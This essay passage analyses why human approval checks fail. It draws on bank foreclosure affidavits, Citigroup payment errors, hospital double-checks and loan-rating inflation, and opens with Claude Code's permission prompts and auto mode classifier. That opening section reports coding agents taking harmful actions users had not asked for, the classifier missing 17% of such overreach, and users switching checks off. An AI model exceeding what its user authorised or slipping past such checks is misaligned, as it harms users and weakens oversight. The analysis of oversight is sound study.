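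Evidence from real use points the same way, but is weaker. Anthropic had an AI model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged between May and June 2026, from customers who had agreed to share their data. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode and may have kept manual approval for riskier work. The sample also covers only flagged sessions, so it doesn't show how often such harm occurs overall in either mode.

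A classifier that blocks dangerous commands is only useful if it lets ordinary ones through. Anthropic reports that an earlier version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary commands from its own staff. That version also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on deliberately ambiguous tasks, found that the classifier missed a far larger share of unauthorised actions.

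In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Simon Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps will not make them safe. However, auto mode's classifier would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Plans, commands and refunds

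Users who approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts reject 39% of the plans it presents before starting a piece of work. Anthropic sees this as a sign that people scrutinise some requests more than others. An employer might conclude that approvers do a good job when they get a few important decisions instead of hundreds of small ones.

That may be right, but the 39% is weak evidence for it. A user can reject a safe, sensible plan because they would rather do the job another way. Plans also differ from commands in length, frequency and subject, and any of these could explain the gap. There is also no count of how many dangerous plans users caught. The 39% does suggest that people read plans and have opinions about them, while the 97% gives less reason to think they do the same with commands.

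Commands are hard to read, and some testers in the coding study may not have understood the one they approved, but anyone can understand a refund request such as "$40, kettle, faulty". However, someone who understands commands can recognize a dangerous one, whereas a false refund claim can look exactly like a true one. An approver could read every refund request carefully and still miss the false ones, because the evidence is in the order history or the returned box. The coding study therefore doesn't estimate how many false refunds a person would catch.

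The effect of repetition is more likely to carry over, though it probably won't set in at the same point. An approver reaches the fiftieth refund after an hour and a half at 108 seconds each, but after about nine minutes at 11 seconds each. A business that wants its own figure can copy the study's method by planting a few false requests among the real ones, making sure no money is paid out on them, and counting how many the approver refuses.

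Coding users have also found ways to stop the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, Anthropic reports, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks switched off. Gusto, a payroll software firm, adopted auto mode because weariness with the prompts was pushing its engineers to bypass them. Like the manager who gives a trusted cashier the override code, these users had decided that the step was not worth the interruption. Their employers may still have believed that a person was checking every command.

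### Foreclosure papers that nobody read

Banks unintentionally ran a much larger version of the same experiment. In 23 US states and jurisdictions, a lender generally has to go to court to take the home of a borrower who has stopped paying. The lender files an affidavit, a sworn statement in which an employee confirms from personal knowledge that the borrower owes the stated amount. Judges usually decided these cases from written filings without a trial, so nobody was likely to question an affidavit that its signer had not read.

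Several people handled each affidavit. At JPMorgan Chase, for example, a specialist filled in the amounts and a supervisor swore that they were right, a role much like that of a bank's checker. A notary then had to confirm the signer's identity and watch them sign, but was not responsible for checking the amounts.

In autumn 2010 it came out that many of the signers had not been checking them either. The best-known was Jeffrey Stephan, who led a team at Ally Financial, formerly GMAC. According to ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal*, Stephan testified to signing 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, and possibly 10,000, without verifying them. *A Summary of the Foreclosure and Claims Process Reviews* (2012), from the internal watchdog of the US housing department (HUD), gives a rate of 400 affidavits a day.

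The ABA Journal, the magazine of the American Bar Association, calculated that 10,000 documents a month left Stephan a minute and a half for each. That estimate is generous because it assumes 250 hours of work a month. Six hours a day for 21 working days would leave about 45 seconds per document. Either is enough time to read a name and an amount, but not to compare the amount with the borrower's payment history. Stephan admitted to signing without reading, so most of that time went unused.

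The clearest evidence that signers had too little time to do the job properly comes from Wells Fargo, where some signed up to 600 documents a day. The HUD Office of Inspector General's *Wells Fargo Bank Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) describes how staff told senior managers that they could not cope with the workload. In March 2008 management responded by cutting the time for processing affidavits from 5–7 days to 24–48 hours. Signers were told by email that documents would arrive by nine in the morning and had to be ready by noon, with a suggestion that they set aside 30 minutes a day. They often had more than 100 documents to get through, which left less than 18 seconds for each if they kept to the half-hour.

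To show how many staff the department needed, one manager and her team then began reading and verifying each affidavit before signing it, and planned to continue for two weeks. Within days the backlog was so large that senior managers noticed. They told her to stop what they called an unauthorised study and go back to signing unread documents. She had changed only whether people read the documents, so the backlog is good evidence that the department had too few staff to read them. This is one manager's account, though, and a manager who wants more staff has a reason to stress the workload.

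Even with more time for each affidavit, some signers at Wells Fargo might not have known what a wrong one looked like. The bank gave them the title "vice president of loan documentation" solely so that they could sign. One had worked at a pizza restaurant and as a bank teller, and another on a factory production line. Most told the HUD Office of Inspector General that nothing in their education or previous work had prepared them for the task. They received no training in it until October 2010.

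The notaries were no more able to catch problems. They notarised up to 1,000 documents a day, including unsigned ones, and some notaries lent their stamps to other people. Under the bank's timetable, signers had to finish by noon and notaries received the documents by half past twelve, so the notaries could not have watched anybody sign. The affidavit still carried two names, and a judge could not have told that neither person had done what the law required.

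### Targets that reward speed

Managers at Bank of America measured how fast people signed documents. One notary stated that the bank set a target of 75 to 80 documents an hour, or 45 to 48 seconds each, and judged him on whether he met it. HUD Office of Inspector General's *Bank of America Corporation Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012) also quotes staff reviews from 2009 and 2010 that give a standard of 49 affidavits an hour, or 73 seconds each. In one review, an employee was praised for notarising at about 122% of the standard.

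A target like this affects even people who have time to spare. An employee who finishes an affidavit in 40 seconds could spend the other 33 checking the figures, but would get no credit for it and would have a worse number at the end of the year. The bank's quality control did not correct this. Employees responsible for it testified that they concentrated on whether the name and title stamps were straight and legible, so someone could meet the bank's standards for speed and accuracy without reading the affidavits.

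Managers did not always enforce the targets strictly. One employee completed about 40 affidavits an hour against the standard of 49, and the reviewer called the figures low but acceptable. The workload also grew from 4,000 documents in November 2009 to more than 64,000 in April 2010, so Bank of America's records can't separate the effect of the targets from that of volume. Former staff described signing stacks 12 to 18 inches high without review, and signing during meetings about something else, which suggests that the practice did not depend on anyone timing the work.

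The targets at JPMorgan Chase applied to the specialists who asked for signatures. They had a goal of preparing 40 affidavits a day, and each had to be complete and signed within seven days. In the HUD Office of Inspector General's *JPMorgan Chase Bank N.A. Foreclosure and Claims Process Review* (2012), specialists said they sometimes had between 100 and 700 waiting. One said she sought out the supervisors who signed the "quickest".

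This is the same problem as the "easy touch" manager at Coles Myer, but without the dishonesty. If requesters can choose their approver and have a deadline to meet, the approver who reads carefully gets fewer requests and the one who doesn't read gets more. Suppose two supervisors each handle half of 100 affidavits and only one of them reads, so 50 get a proper check. If specialists learn to send 80 to the faster signer, only 20 do, though neither supervisor has changed how they work. A refund system can avoid this by assigning each request to an approver at random.

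The inspectors found errors, but too few affidavits had supporting records to estimate how common the errors were. Of 36 Chase affidavits, the bank could document the amounts in only four, and three of those were wrong about late charges and interest. Inspectors checked the arithmetic of seven Bank of America affidavits. The interest was off by $16 to $470, but the principal matched the bank's insurance claim in all seven. If unread affidavits were usually right about the principal, signers would rarely have seen harm from not reading them.

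The harm to the banks came later, in February 2012, when five mortgage companies, including these four, agreed to a single $25 billion settlement with the Justice Department and 49 state attorneys general over their foreclosure practices. The inspectors' reviews, which the department used in the negotiations, are not entirely neutral, because the banks did not get to comment on the drafts. But the banks also restricted the inspectors' access, and their lawyers sat in on interviews, which makes it less likely that employees exaggerated.

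### Clicking through the warnings

Shop staff who supervise self-checkouts could easily form a habit of approving. When the weight in the bagging area does not match what the customer has scanned, the machine stops and calls an attendant, who clears the alert with a card or a code. Like a manager at a till, the attendant is a second person who can see the goods, but may be looking after several machines. If six machines each raise an alert every three minutes, the attendant has 120 alerts an hour to clear, or 30 seconds for each, including the walk.

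Suppose also that one alert in 100 comes from an unpaid item and the rest from handbags, toddlers and unreliable scales. An attendant who clears every alert without looking will be right 99 times out of 100, and will probably never find out about the unpaid item. These numbers are illustrative, but a shop could measure how its own attendants behave by re-scanning a sample of baskets after they clear the alert.

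On 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup's London trading arm meant to sell a collection of shares worth $58 million. According to the UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader entered 58 million as the number of units instead of the value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion, and the trader faced hundreds of warnings at once.

The trader checked the order, but the system could not get the price from its data feed, so it used −1 and showed a value of −58,000,000. Apart from the minus sign, that was the number the trader expected. Other boxes on the screen showed the true total, but the trader did not look at them.

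A pop-up then listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Some came from "hard blocks", limits that a trader cannot override, and these stopped $248 billion of the order. The trader overrode the rest with one click, without scrolling. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, adds that the warning about the order's total size was at the bottom. Seeing it would not have helped much, because without the price data it gave no total.

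A final box asked the trader to confirm an order of about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount, and the trader clicked "OK". The pop-up had appeared at 08:56 and the orders were on their way by 08:56:40, so the trader spent at most 40 seconds on both boxes. Reading the warnings at one a second would have taken nearly 12 minutes. Nothing required the trader to hurry, and the time was short because the system let a person dismiss 711 warnings as easily as one.

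An earlier incident on the same trading desk suggests that habit may have played a part. In November 2020 a trader closed a pop-up about price limits and sent an order that then went through far too slowly, because a software update had applied the wrong limits. The trader indicated that the pop-up appeared frequently because of data problems. The Prudential Regulation Authority also cites an internal audit from August 2020, which found that nobody in the region was monitoring whether traders had good reason to override such warnings. Managers would therefore not have known if traders had stopped reading them. Neither regulator established that habit led the trader to click through in 2022. Someone who has just seen the expected number on the screen may dismiss warnings for that reason alone.

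The warnings asked the trader to check their own work, and no second person had to approve the order before it went out, so the case is evidence about dismissing prompts, not about a failed second approval. The staff who normally watched such orders were on planned leave, and their desk had been one person short for a year. After the order went out, a colleague covering from another desk received 284 alerts about large orders within six seconds. Staff on that desk were soon busy answering clients who asked why share prices were falling, and did not connect the fall with the alerts.

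A separate monitoring team's filter removed 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. Filtering is a sensible response to too many alerts, but this filter hid the scale of the problem from the people whose job was to spot it. The trader found the mistake without the team's help and cancelled the order at 09:10. The team sent an email about the incident at 09:31. Citigroup had sold $1.4 billion of shares by mistake and lost $48 million. The two regulators fined it a total of about £61.6 million.

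The FCA criticised the pop-up's design, but identified the lack of a hard block on an order's total value as the main failure. Such a block would have stopped the whole order however quickly the trader clicked. Citigroup's New York desk had had one since 2013, and the London desk got one, set at $4 billion, 11 days after the mistake.

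## When the checker relies on the maker's account

The London trader who clicked through 711 warnings in 2022 had no second person approving the order. Two years earlier, three people approved the Revlon payment at Citibank, the same group's main banking unit, and the bank still sent out about $894 million by mistake. The checker had reviewed the entry, but all three people misunderstood the payment software in the same way, so they could not correct one another.

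### Six eyes on one wrong setting

The details are public because Citibank sued to get the money back. Judge Jesse Furman set them out in a 2021 trial opinion, and the Second Circuit's 2022 appeal ruling, *In Re: Citibank August 11, 2020*, repeats his account nearly word for word.

In 2016 Revlon borrowed $1.8 billion, due in 2023. Citibank administered the loan, collecting Revlon's payments and passing them on to the lenders. In August 2020 five lenders were exchanging their shares of the loan for shares of a newer one. Revlon owed these five some interest in cash but not the principal they had lent, because the new loan replaced it. For convenience, Revlon decided to pay every lender the interest earned so far, about $7.8 million in all.

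Citibank's loan software, Flexcube, had no simple way to do this. The easiest method, and perhaps the only one, was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were repaying the entire loan. Flexcube would then pay each lender its interest, while staff diverted the principal to a "wash account" inside the bank. Afterwards they could set the loan up again without the five lenders. Unless staff diverted the principal correctly, Flexcube would actually send the lenders almost $900 million.

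The software made this harder. Cadwalader, a law firm, explains in its analysis of the trial ruling that Flexcube sent payments out of the bank by default because most of the bank's wires went to outsiders. To keep the principal in the bank, staff had to tick three boxes, labelled FRONT, FUND and PRINCIPAL, and enter the wash account number for each. Citibank's manual gave this instruction with the word "ALL" in capitals. Judge Park's separate opinion in the appeal, *In re: Citibank August 11, 2020* (2022), fairly describes the boxes as "cryptically named".

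Late in the afternoon of 11 August, Citibank's loan team received instructions to pay the principal to the wash account. Revlon's money for the interest arrived at 4:54 p.m. The transaction needed six-eye approval, which meant a maker, a checker and an approver. The maker and the checker both worked for Wipro, an Indian contractor, and handled only Citibank business. The approver was a senior Citibank manager in Delaware. Between 5:15 and 5:45, the maker built the transaction in Flexcube, setting the PRINCIPAL field to the wash account and leaving the FRONT and FUND fields unchanged.

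All three people believed that setting PRINCIPAL was enough to send the principal to the wash account. At 5:45 the maker emailed the checker that the principal was going there and the interest to the lenders. The checker reviewed the entry, reached the same conclusion and emailed the approver, noting that the principal was "set to Wash". The approver agreed. At the last step Flexcube displayed a warning that money would leave the bank, without giving the amount. A correct payment would have matched the same warning, because the interest had to leave the bank anyway.

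The lenders received their interest and also $893,944,008.52 of principal, which came out of Citibank's own funds.

The emails made the mistake harder to find. The maker had ticked only one box out of three but told the checker that the principal would stay in the bank, and the checker passed the same conclusion to the approver. An approver who compared the email with the screen would have found PRINCIPAL set to the wash account, just as the email described. The error was in the two empty boxes, which are easy to overlook if you don't know they matter.

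Citibank had evidence that the payment was set up wrongly. The manual listed the right settings. Revlon had sent only $7.8 million, enough to cover the interest, but Citibank was about to send out roughly $902 million. Citibank had also prepared statements telling the lenders how much interest to expect, and it wired them more than 100 times as much. Someone who knew nothing about Flexcube's boxes could have noticed either mismatch if they had been able to see the total before the money went out.

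### A match to the penny

Citibank discovered the error the next day and asked for its money back. Lenders who had received about $385 million agreed to return it, but ten investment managers, who controlled more than $500 million of the payment, refused. New York law sometimes lets a creditor keep a mistaken debt repayment, but only if the creditor had no notice of the mistake. The courts therefore had to decide whether the managers should have realised something was wrong, which is much like asking what an approver should have noticed.

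In February 2021 Furman ruled for the managers. He was persuaded most by the amounts, which matched what Revlon owed each lender to the penny. He reasoned that if they had been slightly off, the managers would have had grounds to suspect a typing error. According to Cadwalader, no witness on either side could recall a bank accidentally wiring the exact amount outstanding on a loan.

An exact match is strong evidence against a typing error, but it could not reveal Citibank's mistake. The maker had entered a full repayment, so Flexcube paid each lender its full balance, and the amounts would have matched to the penny whether the repayment was deliberate or accidental.

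The Second Circuit vacated Furman's judgment in September 2022, partly because it saw several reasons for the lenders to be suspicious. Revlon had to give three business days' notice before repaying early, and the lenders had received none. The managers believed Revlon was insolvent by as much as $1.71 billion. The loan was trading at 20 to 30 cents on the dollar, so Revlon could have bought much of it back cheaply instead of repaying it in full. Four days before the payment, Revlon had also launched a complicated exchange of other debt to avoid repaying this loan early.

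None of these clues came from the payment itself, and one question to Citibank would have settled the matter. According to the law firm Choate's summary of the ruling, *Federal Appeals Court Rules Citibank Entitled to Recover $500m Erroneous Payment* (2022), many managers did ask and returned the money once they learned of the error.

The court accepted that the managers had no financial reason to make that call, since learning the truth could only have cost them the money. It therefore asked what a prudent person would have done if they stood to lose by getting it wrong. Approvers can ask themselves the same question, because they also rarely lose their own money when they approve a bad payment.

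Park agreed that Citibank should win, but for the simpler reason that Revlon did not have to repay the loan for another three years. By December 2022 all ten managers had agreed to return the remaining $504 million, and Furman dismissed the case, as Bloomberg's *Citigroup's $900 Million Revlon Blunder Ends With a Dismissal After Bank's Victory* reported. The reversal decided who got the money but did not change the account of how three people came to approve the payment.

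### The $81 trillion entry

Citigroup made a far larger error in April 2024, but this time someone caught it before any money left the bank. The Irish Times' *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81 trillion instead of $280*, which reprints a Financial Times story, traces the error to four payments totalling $280 for a customer's account in Brazil. In mid-March a screening system had blocked the payments as possible breaches of sanctions. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck, so its technology team told an employee to enter them by hand on a backup screen that staff rarely used. The amount field on that screen already contained 15 zeros, which the employee did not delete, so the bank credited the account with $81 trillion.

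A second official, assigned to check the entry before the bank processed it the next morning, also missed the error. Ninety minutes after the entry went through, a third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances. Staff reversed the entry several hours later.

Unlike the Revlon mistake, this one was probably visible to anyone who compared the amount with the original instruction. It is unclear why the second official missed it. The screen was unfamiliar and cumbersome, and people can start approving out of habit after a long run of harmless entries. The third employee did not need to understand the screen or know what the payment was for. The balances recorded what the bank had done, so they looked wrong regardless of what the first employee had intended or what anyone believed about the zeros.

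Estrada (2025), in *Citi's $81 trillion mixup underscores the risks of manual processes*, quotes the bank as saying that it could not have executed a payment of this size and that other controls would have stopped any money from leaving. That may be true, but the bank had reason to reassure its regulators, who had fined it $136 million in 2024 for failing to correct problems with risk control and data management. The bank confirmed the error to Estrada but not the amount. Both Estrada's article and CBS News' *Citi mistakenly credits $81 trillion to customer account* took the $81 trillion figure from the Financial Times, which relied on an internal account and two people familiar with the event, so the three reports are one source for the amount.

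The same Financial Times story reports that Citigroup had ten "near misses" of $1 billion or more in 2024 and 13 the year before. In a near miss, the bank processes the wrong amount but recovers the money. Several former regulators and risk managers thought this number unusual, but banks don't have to report near misses, so nobody can compare them properly. The count also excludes errors where the bank failed to recover the money, so it can't show how often a check comes too late. In the Revlon case, a day's delay led to two years in court for Citibank.

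### What shared errors do to the arithmetic

Suppose that makers get a fraction *e* of transactions wrong. A share *s* of those errors is invisible to anyone who works from the same information, as the Revlon error was to people who all misunderstood the boxes. The checker catches a fraction *c* of the other errors. The errors left after the check, as a fraction of all transactions, are

*e*[*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)]

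Inside the brackets, *s* is the share of errors that no such checker can see, and (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*) is the share that this checker could have caught but missed.

For example, 100 of 10,000 payments (1%) are wrong, and a checker catches 90% of the errors that can be seen. If every error is visible (*s* = 0), the checker catches 90 and 10 remain, or 0.1% of payments. If half are invisible (*s* = 0.5), the checker catches 45 of the 50 visible errors and misses all 50 invisible ones. That leaves the bank with 55 errors, or 0.55% of payments, which is five and a half times as many even though the checker is just as careful.

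Adding more checkers with the same information cannot bring the total below 50 errors. If a second checker also catches 90% of visible errors, they will find an average of 4.5 of the five that remain, leaving 50.5 errors in total, or 0.505%. Even that estimate is optimistic, because the errors that got past the first checker are probably harder to spot.

Now suppose the second check uses different evidence, such as account balances, and catches only half of the errors that reach it, whether or not the first checker could have seen them. This cuts the 55 errors to 27.5. The check would still do better than the careful second checker if it caught just over 8% of the 55 errors, or more than 4.5. A mediocre check with its own evidence can therefore catch more errors than an excellent one without it.

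Furman thought it improbable that "one of the most sophisticated financial institutions in the world" would make such a mistake. If each of Citibank's three people had independently had a 1% chance of misunderstanding the boxes, the chance of all three misunderstanding them would have been one in a million. But people who learn a procedure from one another, or from the same source, tend to learn the same mistakes. If two of them had adopted the first person's understanding, the chance would have been 1%, or 10,000 times higher.

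Engineers who estimate the risk of human error in nuclear power plants use the same arithmetic. A standard method, from a 1983 handbook, sets five levels of dependence between one person's failure and the next. Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, show that all five fit a single equation, which has the same form as the expression in brackets. The levels differ only in the value of *s*. Applied to the same 1% error rate and 90% catch rate, they give:

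| Level of dependence | *s* | Errors left |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0% | 0.100% |
| Low | 5% | 0.145% |
| Moderate | 14.3% | 0.229% |
| High | 50% | 0.550% |
| Complete | 100% | 1.000% |

Even "low" dependence leaves 45% more errors than no dependence. But these values of *s* are little better than guesses. Yang and Park point out that the handbook gave no documented basis for them and recommended revising them as data became available. Engineers have nevertheless used them unchanged for more than four decades.

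Yang and Park estimated *s* from experiments in which students started up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, *s* ranged from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on 12 to 16 trials, in which both actions failed only once or twice. The same student performed both actions, so the numbers don't apply directly to a maker and a checker. In a preliminary analysis, dependence was lower when the two actions took place in different parts of the control display, but higher when they involved different kinds of mental work, such as gathering information and then carrying out a step. The first result fits the idea that separate information helps.

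A business could estimate its own *s* in much the same way. It would first plant some visible errors to see how many its approvers miss, then audit a sample of real requests using evidence the approvers never saw. Suppose approvers miss 10% of the planted errors, and the audit finds 100 errors by makers, 55 of which approvers let through. Then *s* would be (0.55 − 0.10)/(1 − 0.10), or 50%. The audit needs separate evidence because an auditor who rereads the approver's screen will miss the shared errors too, and will conclude that there are hardly any.

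### Second checks on hospital wards

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before one of them gives it to a patient. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, cites observations by Westbrook and colleagues in which nurses carried out more than 90% of the required second checks, but only about 1% were fully independent. Most were "primed", meaning that the first nurse's information or behaviour had influenced the second nurse's check, as when a nurse holds up a syringe and asks a colleague, "five millilitres, yes?" The primed checks did not significantly reduce medication errors.

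Nurses had practical reasons for checking this way. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, based on observation and interviews in children's wards, described the second check as "performative at best" and found too few people and too little time to do it independently. Some nurses also thought independent checks were pointless for familiar medicines and patients, and one said, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". That is reasonable if somebody compared Wednesday's dose with the doctor's order. But if Wednesday's nurse misread the order, everyone who relies on that dose repeats the mistake, and three days of agreement look like three independent checks.

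It is not well established whether truly independent checks would do much better. *Analysis of omission of antimicrobial doses in Intensive Care Units* cites a systematic review that found insufficient evidence that two nurses make fewer errors than one. Most of the reviewed studies had not defined independent checking or measured how often nurses did it, so they may have been testing primed checks. The intensive care study found omitted doses in 11 of 260 double-checked prescriptions, and reports that double-checking cut the risk of an omission by 30%. Staff may have double-checked different kinds of prescription from those they checked once, but the result is plausible because a second person can see a missed dose without any separate information.

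### What makes a check independent

A check is independent if its errors do not share a cause with the errors of the person being checked. Separate logins or separate people don't ensure this. The three people who handled the Revlon payment worked for two employers, and the approver was a senior manager, but all three had the same mistaken belief about the boxes.

The most direct way to make a check independent is to use a source that the maker did not supply. The nursing review describes a second nurse who reads the original order, compares it with the medicine, and looks at the first nurse's check only after finishing their own. In a shop, a manager could search for the sale of a kettle by card number before hearing the cashier's account of it. But if the cashier has typed "bought 3 May, faulty" into the order record, a manager who reads it there is still relying on the cashier. Allfirst's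 managers made this mistake when they accepted a trade confirmation that Rusnak had produced.

An approver can also ask a different question about the same transaction. Citibank's checkers asked, in effect, whether the maker had set the principal to go to the wash account. If they had asked how much money would leave the bank and how much had come in, the answers would have been hard to reconcile. Which question the checker asks matters more than how much effort goes into the answer. Some systems make the checker re-enter the amount without seeing the maker's entry, then compare the two. This would probably have caught the $81 trillion error, unless the checker's amount field was also prefilled with 15 zeros. It would not have caught the Revlon error, because the checker would have ticked the same single box.

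Sometimes the approver needs to know something that the maker does not. The investment managers knew that Revlon was short of money, and someone who had recently read Citibank's manual would have known about FRONT and FUND. A colleague from the stockroom may know that the shop has never sold that brand of kettle, while a second cashier might not. Employers who, for convenience, choose approvers from the same team with the same training give up this difference in knowledge. A second copy of an AI model may be a poor check on the first because it also has the same training.

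Approvers who ignore the maker's account to stay independent avoid its errors but also lose useful information, since the cashier has talked to the customer and the manager may not have. An approver can keep most of the benefit of independence by reaching a provisional answer before reading the maker's explanation, but looking things up still takes time.

Suppose a shop handles 1,000 refunds of $40 each, and a manager spends 90 seconds searching the sales records for each one. That is 25 hours of work, or $500 at $20 an hour. If the only problem is honest mistakes, and 0.55% of refunds are still wrong after the ordinary check, a search that finds half of those errors saves at most about $110, so it is not worth doing.

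At the 9% rate that Dayton Hudson estimated for refunds without receipts, 90 of the 1,000 claims would be false. Suppose 81 of these read just like genuine claims. An approver who reads carefully but sees only the claim might stop eight of the other nine, so the shop would pay about 82 false claims. A second careful reader would reduce that to 81. A search of the sales records that exposed half of the 82 would save about $1,640, more than three times the cost of the search, as long as the shop did not treat every missing record as proof that a claim was false.

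## How requesters adapt to an approver

People who repeatedly send requests to the same approver learn what that approver checks. Thieves at Coles Myer, for example, switched to vouchers once the stores stopped paying cash without a receipt. Staff who don't intend to steal adapt too. An employee who thinks a customer deserves $40 but expects the manager to cut the figure may ask for $50. The best measurements of this habit come from small-business lending, because banks record both the requester's proposal and the approver's decision.

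### Inflated credit ratings at six banks

*Internal Control and Strategic Communication within Firms* (Brown, Schaller and colleagues, 2015) studies how six regional Swiss banks rated small businesses. The data cover 10,568 ratings that 580 loan officers proposed for 3,661 firms between 2006 and 2013. Ratings run from 1 (most likely to default) to 8 (least likely) and affect the terms the bank can offer.

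All six banks used the same software, which first scored the firm's accounts, age and repayment history. The loan officer then answered seven questions on topics such as management quality and the industry's outlook, marking the firm as below average, average or above average. The software combined the score and the answers into a rating. The officer could override the rating by any number of notches, but had to file a report giving the reason. The banks accepted reasons as vague as "bank-specific reasons".

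Credit officers had to approve 77% of loan officers' ratings and could change them, while the rest were final. Whether a rating needed approval depended on the loan officer's rank and the bank's exposure to the client, so loan officers could tell in advance whether someone would check their work. Loan officers' pay and promotion also depended partly on how much they lent, while credit officers' did not.

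Brown and colleagues measured how far a loan officer had pushed a rating by comparing it with the one the software would have produced if the officer had answered "average" throughout and made no override. Officers pushed ratings up by an average of 0.06 notches when their rating was final and 0.28 when it needed approval. After allowing for the client's finances, size and industry, and for the officer's experience and gender, the need for approval raised ratings by 0.197 notches, equivalent to one extra notch on roughly one rating in five.

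Credit officers cut the ratings they reviewed by an average of 0.12 notches, just over half of the raw gap of 0.22. The approved ratings still ended up about 0.16 notches above the neutral figure, compared with 0.06 for ratings that nobody had checked.

Credit officers mainly cut overrides, taking back about 0.17 of each notch a loan officer added that way. They took back about 0.01 of each notch gained through the seven answers, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. An override is easy to spot in the file, but someone who has never met the client can hardly contradict an opinion such as "above-average management."

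Experienced loan officers behaved as if they knew this. Brown and colleagues split the ratings according to whether the officer had already completed more than 22, the median number per officer, and measured how much the need for approval raised the proposed rating in each group:

| Extra notches when a rating needed approval | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Through the seven answers | 0.045 | 0.129 |
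| Through overrides | 0.160 | 0.072 |
| Total | 0.205 | 0.201 |

Experience left the amount of inflation unchanged, but moved most of it to the place where credit officers rarely corrected it.

### Strategy or optimism

The loan officers rated clients much more generously when someone checked their ratings. They answered "average" and made overrides about as often with a check as without one, but with a check they used their discretion more in the client's favour. An officer who likes a client may sincerely believe that the firm is better than its accounts, but that belief would not explain the difference, because it should raise ratings whether or not anyone checks them.

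Three banks required approval for 90% or more of ratings and two for almost none, so a difference in pay or culture between banks could look like an effect of approval. Only one bank had many ratings both with and without required approval. The gap there was 0.164 notches, but it fell to 0.093, small enough to be chance, once the researchers allowed for the officers' experience. Experience and the need for approval went together at that bank, so their effects are hard to separate.

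The shift from overrides to answers is better evidence of strategy, because growing optimism about clients would not change how an officer expresses that optimism. But only 126 officers had completed enough ratings to count as experienced, and officers who rate many clients may differ from those who rate few.

Surprisingly, loan officers did not change their next proposal after a credit officer corrected them. Brown and colleagues take this to mean that the loan officers had expected corrections all along. They may also have learned from colleagues or from the general pattern of decisions. Exaggerating had little downside, because credit officers trimmed the most generous loan officers' proposals no more heavily than the others'.

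The inflated ratings still contained useful information. At two of the banks, the researchers could match 3,889 ratings with 161 later defaults. Among financially weak firms, each notch that a loan officer added was associated with a default rate about 4 percentage points lower when the officer's rating was final, and 5.5 points lower when it needed approval. Loan officers seem to have reserved their upgrades for clients who deserved them. The credit officers' corrections were unrelated to which firms defaulted.

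The second person did poorly here, though the result rests on few defaults. When a credit officer cuts a rating, the bank may respond by demanding more collateral, which could prevent the default that would have proved the cut right. Brown and colleagues note that earlier research found that an internal review did reduce credit risk in mortgage lending, where loan officers have less discretion.

Requesters can still manipulate an approval based on facts rather than opinions if they supply the facts. In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) examined almost 250,000 retail loan applications and found that loan officers whose pay depended on volume manipulated ratings even when software calculated them from hard information alone.

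### What a manager teaches by trimming

Suppose a shop lets staff request store credit for customers with a complaint, and a manager decides the amount. The manager suspects that staff exaggerate, so she cuts every request by a quarter. After a few requests, an employee whose customer has lost $40 notices that asking for $40 produces $30, while asking for $53.33 produces $40. Once all the staff ask for a third too much, cutting by a quarter is the right response, and the manager's suspicion becomes justified. Most customers get what they would have got if nobody had padded or cut the requests. But when a new employee honestly asks for $40, the customer gets $30.

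Employees can pad their requests further if they want to give the customer more than the manager does. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* models a sender who reports information to someone who lacks it and bears a cost for misrepresenting it. The sender almost always claims more than they would if the other person knew the truth, and how much more depends on the cost of lying.

A simplified version shows why. The employee would like the customer to get *b* dollars more than the true loss, pads the request by *p* dollars and expects the manager to deduct *d*. The employee chooses *p* to make this sum as small as possible:

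(*p* − *d* − *b*)² + *kp*²

The first part is the squared gap between what the customer gets and what the employee wants them to get. In the second part, *k* measures how much the employee dislikes lying or fears being caught. The sum is smallest when *p* − *d* − *b* + *kp* = 0. A manager who knows the usual padding deducts exactly that much, so *d* = *p*, which leaves

*p* = *b*/*k*

If *b* is $10 and *k* is 0.5, employees pad by $20. They ask for $60 for a $40 loss, the manager deducts $20, and the customer gets $40. The padding doesn't get the customer any extra money, but an employee who asked for the true $40 would get the customer only $20. Doubling *k* to 1 halves the padding to $10. Employees who hardly mind lying pad by far more.

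A cap on refund requests makes them less informative. If staff can't ask for more than $100, everyone whose customer has lost $80 or more asks for $100, and the manager can't tell an $80 loss from a $100 one. The highest claims bunch together in the same way in Kartik's full model.

The Swiss credit officers deducted less than this manager, leaving nearly half of the extra inflation in place. But the example shows why cutting requests without regard to the facts of the case is a bad habit. If the manager reduces a $53.33 request to $40 because the receipt shows $40, the employee learns to claim what the receipt shows, but if the manager reduces it on the assumption that staff always exaggerate, the employee learns to exaggerate more.

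### Officers who answer for their ratings

In the equation, padding shrinks when the requester is penalized more heavily for a false report. Something similar happened at a large state-owned Chinese bank studied by Qian, Strahan and Yang (2015) in *The Impact of Incentives and Communication Costs on Information Production and Use*. Until 2002, a group of loan officers produced each borrower's credit rating, and no officer was personally accountable for it. China had joined the World Trade Organization in December 2001, and its state-owned banks expected foreign competition. The bank began requiring individual officers to sign their ratings, and it could hold them liable for bad loans that resulted from inaccurate or biased ratings.

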